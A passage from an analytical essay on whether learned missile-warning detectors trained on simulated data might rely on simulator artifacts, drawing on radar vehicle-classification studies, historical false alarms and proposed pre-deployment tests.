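The sum runs over every group *S* of the other regions, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of regions in the group, *n* is the total number of regions, and *v*(*S*) is the network's score when only the regions in *S* are visible. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 when region *i* is added to an empty image, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other region is already visible, and 1/3 when both other regions are already visible.

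Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's score is 0 when it sees nothing, 3 for the vehicle alone, 2 for the ground alone and 1 for the shadow alone. The vehicle and ground together score 8, the vehicle and shadow 5, the ground and shadow 3, and the whole image 10. The ground's value is then

(2 − 0)/3 + (8 − 3)/6 + (3 − 1)/6 + (10 − 5)/3 = 3.5

The same calculation gives 5 for the vehicle and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 10, so the ground's share of the decision is 35%.

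Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with weak random noise instead of black, because black resembles a shadow. They calculated the shares for eight networks trained on MSTAR:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ground's share | Vehicle's share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 92.8% |
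| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 98.2% |

The most accurate network drew about half of its decision from the ground and about a quarter from the vehicle, but its use of the ground may not be why it was the most accurate. AM-CNN relied on the ground least and had the third-highest accuracy. Across all eight networks, the correlation between reliance on the ground and accuracy is only about 0.5, which could easily be chance in so small a group. For a missile detector, the important result is that networks within about one point of each other in test accuracy, such as ConvNeXt-Tiny and AM-CNN, differed widely in how much they used the ground.

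The ground's share in A-ConvNet's decisions rose early in training, which fits the theory that networks first learn whichever cue is easiest to extract. A-ConvNet is the only network whose training Li and colleagues describe in detail. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from their surroundings, the vehicle's contribution in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise tended to raise the score for the right answer.

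### Brightness and texture

Li and colleagues then looked for the property of the ground that the networks were using. One candidate was its brightness relative to the vehicle, which they measured in decibels as

contrast = 20 × log₁₀(average vehicle brightness / average ground brightness)

A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a contrast of about 12 decibels. Each type of vehicle had its own typical contrast, which was similar in the training and test images. To remove this cue, the researchers drew a random contrast between 11 and 14 decibels for each image and rescaled the brightness of the ground to match. If an image had a contrast of 8 decibels and the random value was 12, they would darken the ground to about 63% of its original brightness and leave the vehicle unchanged.

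The networks relied less on the ground after its brightness was rescaled, so they had been using that brightness. The larger networks still relied heavily on the ground, however. Rescaling preserves the pattern of bright and dark spots, and Li and colleagues concluded that large networks were memorizing this texture. That explanation is plausible, but the larger networks also differed in design and had first been trained on ordinary photographs.

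Randomizing a single property of the background in simulated missile scenes may therefore leave other usable cues in place. For example, if engineers equalized the average brightness of clouds in launch scenes and harmless scenes, a model could still tell the scenes apart by the clouds' texture.

### What a share can and cannot measure

A Shapley share depends on what fills the hidden regions, so it is less exact than its decimal places make it look. If the researchers in the invented example fill hidden regions with black, and black ground confuses the network, the vehicle alone might score 1 instead of 3, and the vehicle and shadow together 2 instead of 5. With the other scores unchanged, the ground's share rises from 35% to 48%, although the network and its answer to the whole image are the same.

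Published shares vary for the same network design. Peng and colleagues put the ground's share in A-ConvNet at 24.0%, while Li and colleagues put it at 35.9%, but their figures for AM-CNN and MVGGNet were close. The two groups trained their networks separately and computed the shares from different versions of the network's score. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) gives MVGGNet a share of 55.7% on other data, after dividing the image into two regions instead of three. The paper describes the Shapley value as a rough estimate.

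A region's share also includes part of any bonus from its interaction with other regions. In the invented example, the vehicle and the ground together score 8, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate scores. The formula splits this bonus equally, so 1.5 of the ground's 3.5 points exist only because the vehicle is also visible. The bonus might come from the vehicle's outline against the ground or from its contrast, which are both different from recognizing a patch of grass.

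Li and colleagues measured these interactions, and in seven of the eight networks the strongest was between the vehicle and the ground. A rough calculation from their figures, which ignores any effect that requires all three regions, removes the interactions from the ground's value. The value falls from 2.7 to about 0.2 in AM-CNN, but only from 5.4 to about 3.7 in ConvNeXt-Tiny. AM-CNN therefore seems to have used the ground mainly in combination with the vehicle and its shadow, while ConvNeXt-Tiny seems to have made much more use of the ground by itself. The paper's conclusion that these networks overfit to the ground is better supported for ConvNeXt-Tiny than for AM-CNN.

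### Replacing the ground

Peng and colleagues tested reliance on the background more directly by replacing the ground in the test images while keeping the vehicle and its shadow. The new ground came from larger scenes that the same radar had recorded for MSTAR. In a separate test, they kept the original ground but made it 3 decibels darker, a reduction of about 30%.

| Network | Ground's share | Points lost with other real ground | Points lost with darker ground | Points lost with other real ground, after correction |
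|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 24.0% | 47.6 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| AM-CNN | 27.8% | 48.9 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| ResNet18 | 30.4% | 56.7 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| MVGGNet | 32.8% | 69.7 | 63.1 | −0.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 34.8% | 72.7 | 55.3 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.0% | 64.8 | 36.4 | 3.7 |

All six networks scored between 96% and 98.4% on the original test images. With new ground, their accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Pasting a vehicle onto other ground can leave a visible seam, which might explain some of the loss. The loss on darker ground is harder to explain, because accuracy fell by 24 to 63 points even though darker ground makes the vehicle stand out more. This drop meets the definition of artifact reliance, with the ground in place of a simulator artifact, and is stronger evidence of it than any of the Shapley shares.

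Except for MobileNetV2, networks that drew a larger share of their decisions from the ground lost more accuracy when the ground changed. The share did not predict the size of the loss, though. A network that drew a quarter of its decision from the ground lost about half of its accuracy.

### Training networks to ignore the ground

The simplest remedy, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, is to remove the ground from every image. This requires an accurate outline of each vehicle, and Peng and colleagues object that a user is unlikely to have one before knowing which vehicle the image shows.

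Their own method needs outlines only during training. They copied each training image, replacing the ground with random noise or a blank area, and trained the network to classify both versions correctly. They also penalized differences between the network's internal responses to the two versions, most heavily where the responses differed most. The ground's share fell below 9% in all six networks, and the drop in accuracy on new real ground shrank to less than five points (see the table's last column). Accuracy on the ordinary test changed by between +0.1 and −1.3 points.

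Even after the correction, the three networks designed for ordinary photographs lost between 17 and 22 points when the ground became 3 decibels brighter. The new ground came from the same radar and collection, so the test did not cover very different terrain.

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal diagram in which features of the vehicle and the ground both influence the network's answer. The paper treats the ground as a confounder, a variable that creates a misleading association, and applies a standard formula for removing its effect. In practice, a second network learns to weight the features that the first extracts.

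This raised accuracy on MSTAR's standard test from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16, a widely used image network, and from 95.7% to 98.2% for ResNet18. On unfamiliar versions of the T-72 tank, VGG16 improved from 90.9% to 94.0%. None of these tests replaced the ground, so they do not establish that the networks stopped using it. The method also does not identify which features come from the ground. The weights are learned from the same labels, so they could favour ground features wherever those predict the right answer, and some of the improvement may come from adding a second network.

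Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) address the harder case of unfamiliar backgrounds in *A New Causal Inference Framework for SAR Target Recognition*. They estimate the background's effect on the prediction and subtract it. They report that this improved several existing networks on both MSTAR and SAMPLE, the paired set of real and simulated images.

### New ground and new vehicles

In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) concludes that researchers should use MSTAR to develop and debug classifiers, not to predict how they will perform in operation. The dataset is too easy because its vehicles are centred, its backgrounds are uniform and each scene contains a single object. Milligan's network scored 93% on MSTAR and 41% on data described as coming from the newer ATRNet-STAR, in which the vehicles were shifted and rotated.

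The 52-point drop is weak evidence, and Milligan calls it preliminary. The MSTAR result covers seven kinds of object and the second result covers ten, four of which are not among the seven, so the two scores do not measure the same task. The ten are also MSTAR's own military vehicles, whereas ATRNet-STAR contains 40 civilian types. *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes an official version of ATRNet-STAR that adds MSTAR's ten vehicles, which may explain the mismatch.

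Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR are easier to interpret. Although the data set covers five scenes, including a factory and woodland, a network given only the surroundings still identified the vehicle 63.3% of the time on a random split of the images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The position of the hidden square could not account for this accuracy, since a network given only that position scored 5.2%.

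Shaya then trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the other three. Accuracy on whole images was 96.8% in the first two scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. A network given only a square around the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the surroundings had contributed to the first network's errors.

Removing the surroundings outside an 80-pixel-wide square recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. A typical vehicle's box was only 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the network's input was still ground or shadow, which may account for some of the remaining loss. The rest could come from real changes in the vehicle's radar echo, for example from waves that bounce off nearby walls or trees.

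Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network first trained to fill in missing parts of about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network on whole MSTAR images, at 99.1%, but scored 79.2% on the frames of ground alone, where the other network scored 73.3%. Shaya interprets the higher score as greater reliance on the background. Because Shaya retrained SARATR-X on the frames, the score more directly shows that it is better at extracting information from the background. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% with the surroundings removed.

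In Shaya's last experiment, gaps in the training set led the networks to learn a shortcut. The networks trained on images from two viewing angles, one 45 degrees steeper than the other, but ten of the 40 vehicle types appeared only at the shallower angle. In tests at the steeper angle, the networks recognized those ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for networks that had seen no vehicles from that angle. The networks with the incomplete training set had apparently learned that an image from the steeper angle must show one of the 30 types they had seen there, and they assigned 89.5% of the images of the other ten types to one of those 30.

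Missile engineers could cause the same problem with a simulator that has complete data on some missiles and partial data on others. If they simulated the well-known missiles from every satellite's viewpoint but the others from only some, a classifier could learn that an unusual viewpoint rules out the less-known missiles. It would probably do well on the well-known missiles, as Shaya's networks did on the 30 types with complete data, which they recognized 68.6% of the time at the steep angle. An average score over mostly well-known missiles would hide the fault.

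## What real launches and years of peacetime operation can reveal

Researchers could show that radar classifiers relied on the ground because they knew which vehicle was in each image. The operators of a warning system don't have such labels. If their detector reports a launch, they find out within about half an hour whether it was right, because the missiles either arrive or don't. If it reports nothing, they usually have no reason to look again, so years of operation measure false alarms well but missed launches very poorly.

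### The record of a quiet detector

Warning crews often deal with false indications. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported that in 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor events that posed no threat and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Warning satellites compared each detection with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar.

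A learned detector would face the same look-alikes. If it mistook some common kind of real cloud for a launch, its operators would know within days. But they would not notice a fault like the one in the two-cue example that makes the detector miss most launches without raising more false alarms than expected.

Years without a false alarm can be evidence that a detector is blind. Suppose a working detector raises a false alarm once every five years on average, and a blind one never does. The working detector has a 37% chance of going five years without an alarm, so five such years multiply the odds that the detector is blind by about 2.7. Falcone and colleagues expected operators to trust the system more instead.

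The American warning instruction that Hayes analyses defines false alarms and missed launches for the units that warn of regional missile attacks. A unit that releases a "false report" must cancel it immediately. A missed launch is a "mission failure", but a unit cannot record one until someone learns of the launch another way.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 1983 did not involve a learned model. The Soviet Oko satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile's exhaust would appear against black space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that each satellite was in position to do this for about six hours a day.

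On the night of September 26, a computer algorithm reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The satellite pictures available to them did not confirm a launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. A commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up in a way that maximized the sunlight reflected from high clouds. This may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before.

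Podvig cautions that the account rests on memoirs and interviews. He also thinks the danger was smaller than people claim, because higher command centres would probably have recognized the alarm as false even without Petrov's report.

The 1983 alarm is closer to a gap in coverage than a simulator artifact, because the sunlight was real and the developers had apparently not prepared the software for it. A classifier trained on simulated clouds could make the same mistake if the simulator never put the sun at that angle. Operation exposed the fault, but if PBS is right about the alignment, the system ran for about nine months before the conditions occurred. A record of false alarms covers only the conditions that have come up so far.

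### A simulated attack on live displays, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. This incident did not involve a learned model either. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a declassified White House file. A test attack scenario had accidentally entered the warning system, and the operators could not immediately tell that the attack was not real.

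They responded as they would to a real raid. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Software that was testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack had somehow sent its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Press reports at the time blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion.

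NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at two other command posts noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The radars were working normally and detected no missiles, and the satellites showed no launches. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes.

The 1979 case shows that a scripted attack can briefly convince trained people who have never seen a real one. It does not show that a detector can learn simulator artifacts, because the simulated data never passed through a detector. In a June 1980 false alarm, a faulty chip randomly replaced zeros with 2s in messages that gave the number of attacking missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that crews rejected these messages partly because the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack. The 1979 scenario presumably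 did follow such a pattern, since it was written to represent an attack.

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Podvig writes that the army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact.

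The American remedy was to separate testing from operations. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a $16 million test facility that duplicated the functions of the warning computers. Separate testing keeps simulated attacks off live displays, but it would not help with a classifier trained on simulated attacks, because the classifier would bring anything it had learned from the simulator into the live system.

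### How much a run of detected launches proves

The Space Force has tracked thousands of real launches, but that count leaves out any it missed, so it can't show how often a detector misses a launch. To estimate the miss rate, engineers need a list of launches from other sources, such as announced tests or radar tracks, because a list built from the detector's own reports would always give a miss rate of zero.

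Suppose they have such a list, and the detector caught every launch on it. If the detector misses each launch with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of catching all *n* launches is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing so few misses is 5%. With 59 launches and no misses, the bound is 5%, because a detector that missed 5% of launches would detect all 59 only about 4.9% of the time. A bound of 1% takes 299 launches without a miss. One miss in 59 launches raises the bound to about 7.8%, and bringing it back down to 5% would take 93 launches in total with no further misses.

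These figures assume that each launch is a separate test. Repeated launches of the same missile from the same site are not, because they look much alike to the sensor. A classifier that relies on the site's terrain might catch all of them and then miss the same missile somewhere else. A common approximation for the effective number of launches is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of launches of each missile type and ρ measures how similar the results are within a type, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, suppose a detector catches 60 launches, ten each of six types:

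| Similarity within a type (ρ) | Effective number of launches | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | about 16 | about 17% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Engineers would have to estimate ρ, which is difficult when the detector has not missed anything.

The bound also applies only to launches like the ones on the list. Results for single launches may be weak evidence of how a system would perform in a mass attack, and vice versa. Podvig concluded in 2002 that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches, which it had never been required to do. If a classifier had learned to count launches, a long run of detected single launches would at least show that it does not need a large number to respond, but not what it does when hundreds of plumes overlap. For a mass attack *n* is zero, so the formula gives no upper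 bound below 100%.

### When two kinds of sensor agree

Dual phenomenology, which checks infrared detections against radar, protects well against false alarms because sunlight on a cloud does not produce a radar track. The check's effect on missed launches depends on what the system does when only one sensor detects something.

War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 commentary by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, describes a "silent sensor syndrome" in the system that detects nuclear explosions. If the software requires several sensors to agree, it reports fewer real events. If two missile classifiers each missed 10% of launches independently, a system that required both to detect a launch would miss 19%. American command posts did not wait for agreement in 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, they began a conference on any indication of a real threat, or even on ambiguous data.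 With that procedure, the worst outcome is that neither classifier detects the launch.

If the classifiers' errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of launches. Now suppose that a shared artifact blinds both of them in a fraction *c* of launches, and that otherwise each misses a fraction *q* independently. The probability that both miss is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*²

If *c* is 5% and each classifier still misses 10% overall, *q* is about 5.3%, and both miss about 5.3% of launches.

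| Result for a real launch | Independent errors | Shared artifact blinds both in 5% of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect it | 81% | 85.3% |
| Only one detects it | 18% | 9.5% |
| Neither detects it | 1% | 5.3% |

The classifiers agree about 90.5% of the time when they share the artifact, compared with 82% when they don't. A team that took agreement as a sign of reliability would prefer the pair that shares the artifact, even though that pair is more than five times as likely to miss a launch completely.

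Shared errors also weaken the protection against false alarms. If two classifiers each mistook 1% of harmless events for launches and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01% of those events. If a shared artifact fooled both on 0.5% of them, joint false alarms would be about 50 times more common.

Infrared and radar simulators model different physics, so they probably share few rendering artifacts, but they can share a scenario generator, the program that decides which missiles fly, when, and from where. If every scripted attack comes from known silo fields, both classifiers could learn to discount launches from anywhere else. Both might then miss a missile fired from a mobile launcher hidden in a forest, even if its exhaust and radar echo were ordinary. The 5% figure is invented, and the missile studies described earlier do not provide a real one because each used only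 one kind of sensor.

### Fused verdicts in the United States and China

Dual phenomenology also requires officers to know what each sensor detected. In 1979, officers could reject the simulated attack because data from the sensors reached them separately from NORAD's display. Sensor fusion combines the data before anyone judges them. Richter and Tom acknowledge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails.

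Combining the sensors' evidence into one probability can also hide a disagreement between them. Suppose a program starts from even odds and adds each sensor's evidence to the natural logarithm of the odds of a launch. The infrared classifier contributes +8 and the radar classifier −3. The total is +5, so the program reports a 99.3% probability of a launch. On the radar evidence alone, the probability would be under 5%.

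The same sum can suppress a real launch when an artifact in one sensor's training data cancels a correct detection by the other. If the infrared classifier contributes −8 because the real plume lacks the blur of simulated plumes, and the radar classifier correctly contributes +3, the combined probability is 0.7%, compared with 95% from radar alone.

Little is public about machine-learning fusion in the American system. The 2011 instruction rated infrared and radar coverage separately, according to Hayes, but it may be out of date. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for fusion software shows clear interest, but not whether a learned model combines infrared and radar data for strategic warning today, or whether officers would still see a separate result from each sensor.

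More is public about Chinese research. Richter and Tom cite studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that use learned models to combine several sensors' measurements of a ballistic missile into one result. One study, by people associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, aimed to make detection faster and more automated. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a dual-phenomenology safeguard, but concede that this is hard to assess with confidence because its system is secret. Research papers do not show what a military has deployed, and a country can fuse data while still requiring separate confirmation. Richter and Tom suggest that a separate assessment of each type of sensor would be evidence that China requires such confirmation.

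### Crews and older software as a check

Defence officials can reply that a classifier would work alongside human crews and rule-based software. Crews rejected the false attack warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 within minutes. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in 1980 that more false alerts were possible but that human safeguards would prevent any irretrievable action. The Archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks the same alerts could have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

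All of these successes began with an alarm, but when a classifier misses a launch, the crew has no alarm to evaluate. Older software could catch some of the missed launches if it ran alongside the classifier on the same sensor data and could alert the crew by itself. If it caught 80% of those launches, a 10% miss rate would fall to 2%.

This protection is limited because the older software would still raise its own false alarms and miss dim missiles, the errors that a classifier is supposed to reduce. Most importantly, engineers might use the classifier to filter the older software's alarms, which is close to a use that Falcone suggested. If the classifier then misclassified a real launch as clutter, it would cancel a correct detection, and the crew might never learn of it.

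Crews also train on scripted scenarios. War on the Rocks reports that American nuclear exercises usually follow the same pattern: political tension rises, commanders raise the alert level, and extra staff come in before the missiles arrive. Many people on watch do not believe a surprise attack will happen, and Nuño and Standley expect them to look for harmless explanations if one comes. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether crews who handled false data well could have handled a real attack that began with false data. No such attack has occurred, so their question cannot be answered from the record.

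Petrov's reasoning in 1983 shows how a human check can share a classifier's weakness. By his own account, he doubted the alarm partly because the system was new and unreliable, and partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than a few missiles. He was right, but an attack that opened with three missiles would have looked just as implausible to him, and a classifier trained only on mass attacks could reject it for the same reason.

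## Tests that could expose artifact reliance before deployment

A detector that misses launches can run for years without anyone noticing, so engineers have to look for artifact reliance before crews depend on it. A held-out test reveals little about this reliance because the artifact and the signature appear together in all its launch scenes. Seven other tests can supply some of the evidence. Researchers have tried versions of most of them on photographs, sound recordings and radar images, but the published missile studies did not use them to check which cues their networks had learned.

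### Deleting the signature and retraining

Engineers can regenerate all the training scenes without the missile's signature, keep the original labels, and train a new detector on them. They then test it on new scenes that also lack the signature. If half the scenes are labeled "launch" and artifacts don't reveal the labels, the new detector should score about 50%. With 20,000 test scenes, chance alone would rarely produce a score above 50.7%, so a clearly higher score means that artifacts reveal the labels. In the two-cue example, the new detector would score 97.7%.

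The result depends on what the engineers delete. The simplest method is to set only the brightness of the plume to zero. This exposes differences in background, noise or time of day between launch scenes and harmless scenes. But a missile that emits no light has no blur, so the test would miss the round blur. To keep the blur, engineers can replace the plume with a point of light that brightens and fades like a harmless glint, and have the simulator draw it the way it draws missiles. If a new detector can still pick out the launch scenes, it may be responding to how the simulator draws missiles.

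The closest published test is Shaya's radar experiment with the vehicle removed. It has the same weakness, because a high score shows that an artifact is available in the data but does not show that the finished detector relies on it.

A score near 50% can also be misleading. If the simulator makes every plume brighten too smoothly, removing the plume removes that artifact too, so the test cannot detect it. A high score may not come from an artifact. If an adversary keeps its missiles in known silo fields, the location of a bright point is real evidence of a launch, and engineers have to decide how much the detector should rely on it.

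### Changing one thing at a time

Engineers can test the finished detector, without modifying it, on pairs of simulated scenes that contain the same missile and differ in one respect, such as the noise model, the source of the backgrounds, the shape of the blur, the timing of the launches or the script for the trajectories. They then count how often the detector's answer changes. This test directly applies the definition of artifact reliance. In the two-cue example, giving launch scenes the artifact value typical of harmless scenes would make the detector miss the launch in about 90% of them.

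Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, worked out what such changes reveal about a classifier's errors. They consider images made by combining an object, which alone determines the right answer, with a background chosen independently. Suppose that two randomly chosen backgrounds lead the classifier to different answers about the same object a fraction *d* of the time. Rewritten in terms of error rates, their theorem gives

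*d* / 2 ≤ error rate < *d*

If swapping backgrounds changes 18% of a classifier's answers, the classifier is wrong between 9% and 18% of the time. Engineers could calculate this without labels, even for scenes whose right answer nobody knows.

The theorem assumes that the classifier gets every object right against more than half of the backgrounds, and this assumption fails for the most dangerous detectors. If a detector misses a dim missile against 95% of backgrounds, its answers would differ in only 9.5% of pairs of backgrounds. The formula would then put its error rate for that missile below 9.5%, when the true rate is 95%.

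Tests of this kind have found large drops in accuracy. Jin and Rinard report that networks trained on real images of traffic signs and handwritten characters had negligible accuracy after mild background changes that left the object untouched. Peng and colleagues' radar networks also lost much of their accuracy when the ground was replaced, although changing the simulated ground had only a small effect on networks trained with Salsa.

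A change can also make the missile harder to see. A wider blur spreads the missile's light over more pixels, so even a detector that relied only on the signature would miss more launches. Engineers can allow for this by brightening the missile until it stands out as much as before, or by running a simple rule-based detector on the same pairs to see how much its performance drops.

Tests that change one feature at a time can miss artifacts that can substitute for each other. If a detector reports a launch when it finds either a round blur or idealized noise, removing only one of them does not change its output. Testing every combination of five features with two settings each would take 32 sets of scenes, but six well-chosen sets include every combination of settings for any two features.

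Engineers can do some screening before simulating new pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with training examples that contain a suspected cue but have a label that contradicts it. If the classifier gives the answer associated with the cue more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to a stricter test with edited examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile detector reports launches in 30 of 200 harmless scenes with a round blur and in 40 of 2,000 without one. The rates are 15% and 2%, a difference about ten times its standard error. If the blur appears only in missile scenes, engineers would have to render harmless scenes with the blur before they could do this screening.

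All of these methods test only the changes that someone thinks of making.

### Testing on an independent simulator

Engineers can look for artifacts nobody suspects by training a detector on one simulator and testing it on scenes of the same missiles from another, preferably one written by a different team. If the score drops sharply, the detector may have learned something peculiar to the first simulator. Errors in the second simulator could also cause the drop, so engineers would have to find out which differences between the two were responsible.

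In the two-cue example, a second simulator with no trace of the artifact would lower the detector's score from 98.7% to 67.3%, the same score it would get on a real sensor without the artifact. If the second simulator instead drew missiles with a blur half as distinctive, so that the artifact cue averaged +1 in launch scenes and −1 in harmless ones, the detector would score 91.0%. Its developers might accept an eight-point drop as normal, although the detector would still score 67.3% on the real sensor.

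The comparison of the MOCEM and Salsa radar simulators comes closest to a published trial of a cross-test, in which networks trained on one simulator's images are tested on the other's. Camus and colleagues instead tested both sets of networks on real images, so their work measures how much the simulators' differences matter, not how well a cross-test predicts real performance. The two simulators share a developer, vehicle models, and approximations that treat radar waves largely as rays. Neither calculated diffraction, the bending of waves around edges, in this comparison, so a network that relied on its absence would pass a cross-test between them.

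Missile simulators might share even more. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Two American military simulators would therefore probably contain the same description of a foreign missile, including any mistakes in it. They might also use the same attack scripts. A useful second simulator would need its own plume model, sensor model and scenario writers.

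### Inserting signatures into real recordings

Warning satellites record real clouds, sunlight and sensor noise. Engineers can insert simulated missiles into these recordings and check whether the detector still finds them. If it finds far fewer than it does in simulated scenes, it may depend on the simulator's backgrounds or idealized noise. Missiles may also be harder to detect against real clutter, so the engineers should check whether a rule-based detector's detection rate falls as much.

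Inserting a missile leaves its own traces. A real missile's light arrives unevenly, which adds noise to the pixels it falls on. With the round numbers used earlier, a missile contributes 1,000 electrons to a pixel whose total noise is 100 electrons. If the insertion program adds the missile's light but not its noise, the pixel's total noise is 95 electrons. For a missile 100 times brighter, the noise should be about 330 electrons but would still be 95. The detector might respond to this unnaturally steady light, either by reporting it more readily or by dismissing it as a faulty pixel.

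The test therefore needs a control. The engineers run the same insertion program on other recordings with the missile's brightness set to zero, so the program processes the images but adds nothing to them. If the detector reports launches in 1% of untouched recordings and 30% of the processed ones, it is reacting to the processing, and its success with inserted missiles is weak evidence that it can detect real ones. This control adds no missile pixels, so it can't reveal artifacts in them. To check for those, engineers can insert harmless glints as bright as the missiles and see whether the detector reports them as launches.

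Engineers could also use insertion during training, as Jin and Rinard did. They pasted a single artificial example of each traffic sign or character onto backgrounds chosen to be confusing, and the resulting networks did well on real images. Every training image contained a pasted object, so the traces of pasting could not help the networks tell classes apart. Missile engineers could do the same by inserting missiles into some recordings and harmless sources into the rest. The Dutch sonar experiment, which also trained a network on inserted targets, had mixed results.

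A detector that relies on the round blur would pass this test if the inserted missiles had the same blur. Engineers could avoid that by measuring how the real telescope spreads light, for example from its images of stars, and drawing the inserted missiles with the same spread. The test is much weaker at exposing reliance on scenario conventions, because even if engineers insert 200 missiles into one recording, they still have to decide when and where to launch them.

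### Telling real scenes from simulated ones

Another way to find unsuspected artifacts is to train a second classifier to tell real scenes from simulated ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no consistent difference. If it is nearly always right, the simulator leaves some regular trace, and engineers can look for the parts of the scene that the classifier relies on.

A difference between real and simulated scenes may not affect the detector. Suppose the artifact cue averages +2 in simulated launches and 0 in real ones, and the signature is the same in both. The best possible classifier would correctly label launches as real or simulated 84.1% of the time, whether the missile detector gave the artifact double weight or ignored it, because the test doesn't involve the detector. In the Dutch vehicle study, for example, the detector represented real and simulated images as separate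 groups and still did well on real photographs.

A low score is not conclusive either, because a different or larger classifier might have found a difference that this one missed. Judging by eye is even riskier. Camus and colleagues write that their simulated radar images are hard to tell from real ones by eye once the labels are removed, but networks trained on the simulated images misidentified 14% to 19% of the vehicles in real ones.

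The real and simulated scenes also have to match in conditions such as season. If the real recordings come from winter and the simulated ones from summer, the classifier may learn to recognize the season. Simulated mass attacks can't be matched because there are no real scenes to compare them with. The test is most useful for finding possible artifacts, which engineers can then vary one at a time to see whether the detector's output changes.

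### Looking inside the detector

Explanation methods are meant to show what a network bases its answers on. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced an answer. A concept probe measures how strongly an answer depends on a feature that the analyst defines, for example by collecting images that contain it. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most affected an answer. All three seem well suited to finding artifacts because none requires a new simulator.

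In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations can detect spurious cues when the analyst does not know what to look for. They added artificial cues to one class of images in three data sets: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The cues were a visible hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. To confirm that a network had learned a cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the affected class. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

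When the analyst knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, saliency maps did highlight it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and concept probes performed poorly on it even when the analyst defined blur as the concept. This is a bad sign for missile detectors, because a simulator might leave a slight difference in blur.

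The maps also tended to highlight a tag in the image even when the network ignored it, which would have led readers to conclude wrongly that the network relied on the tag. Their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three data sets.

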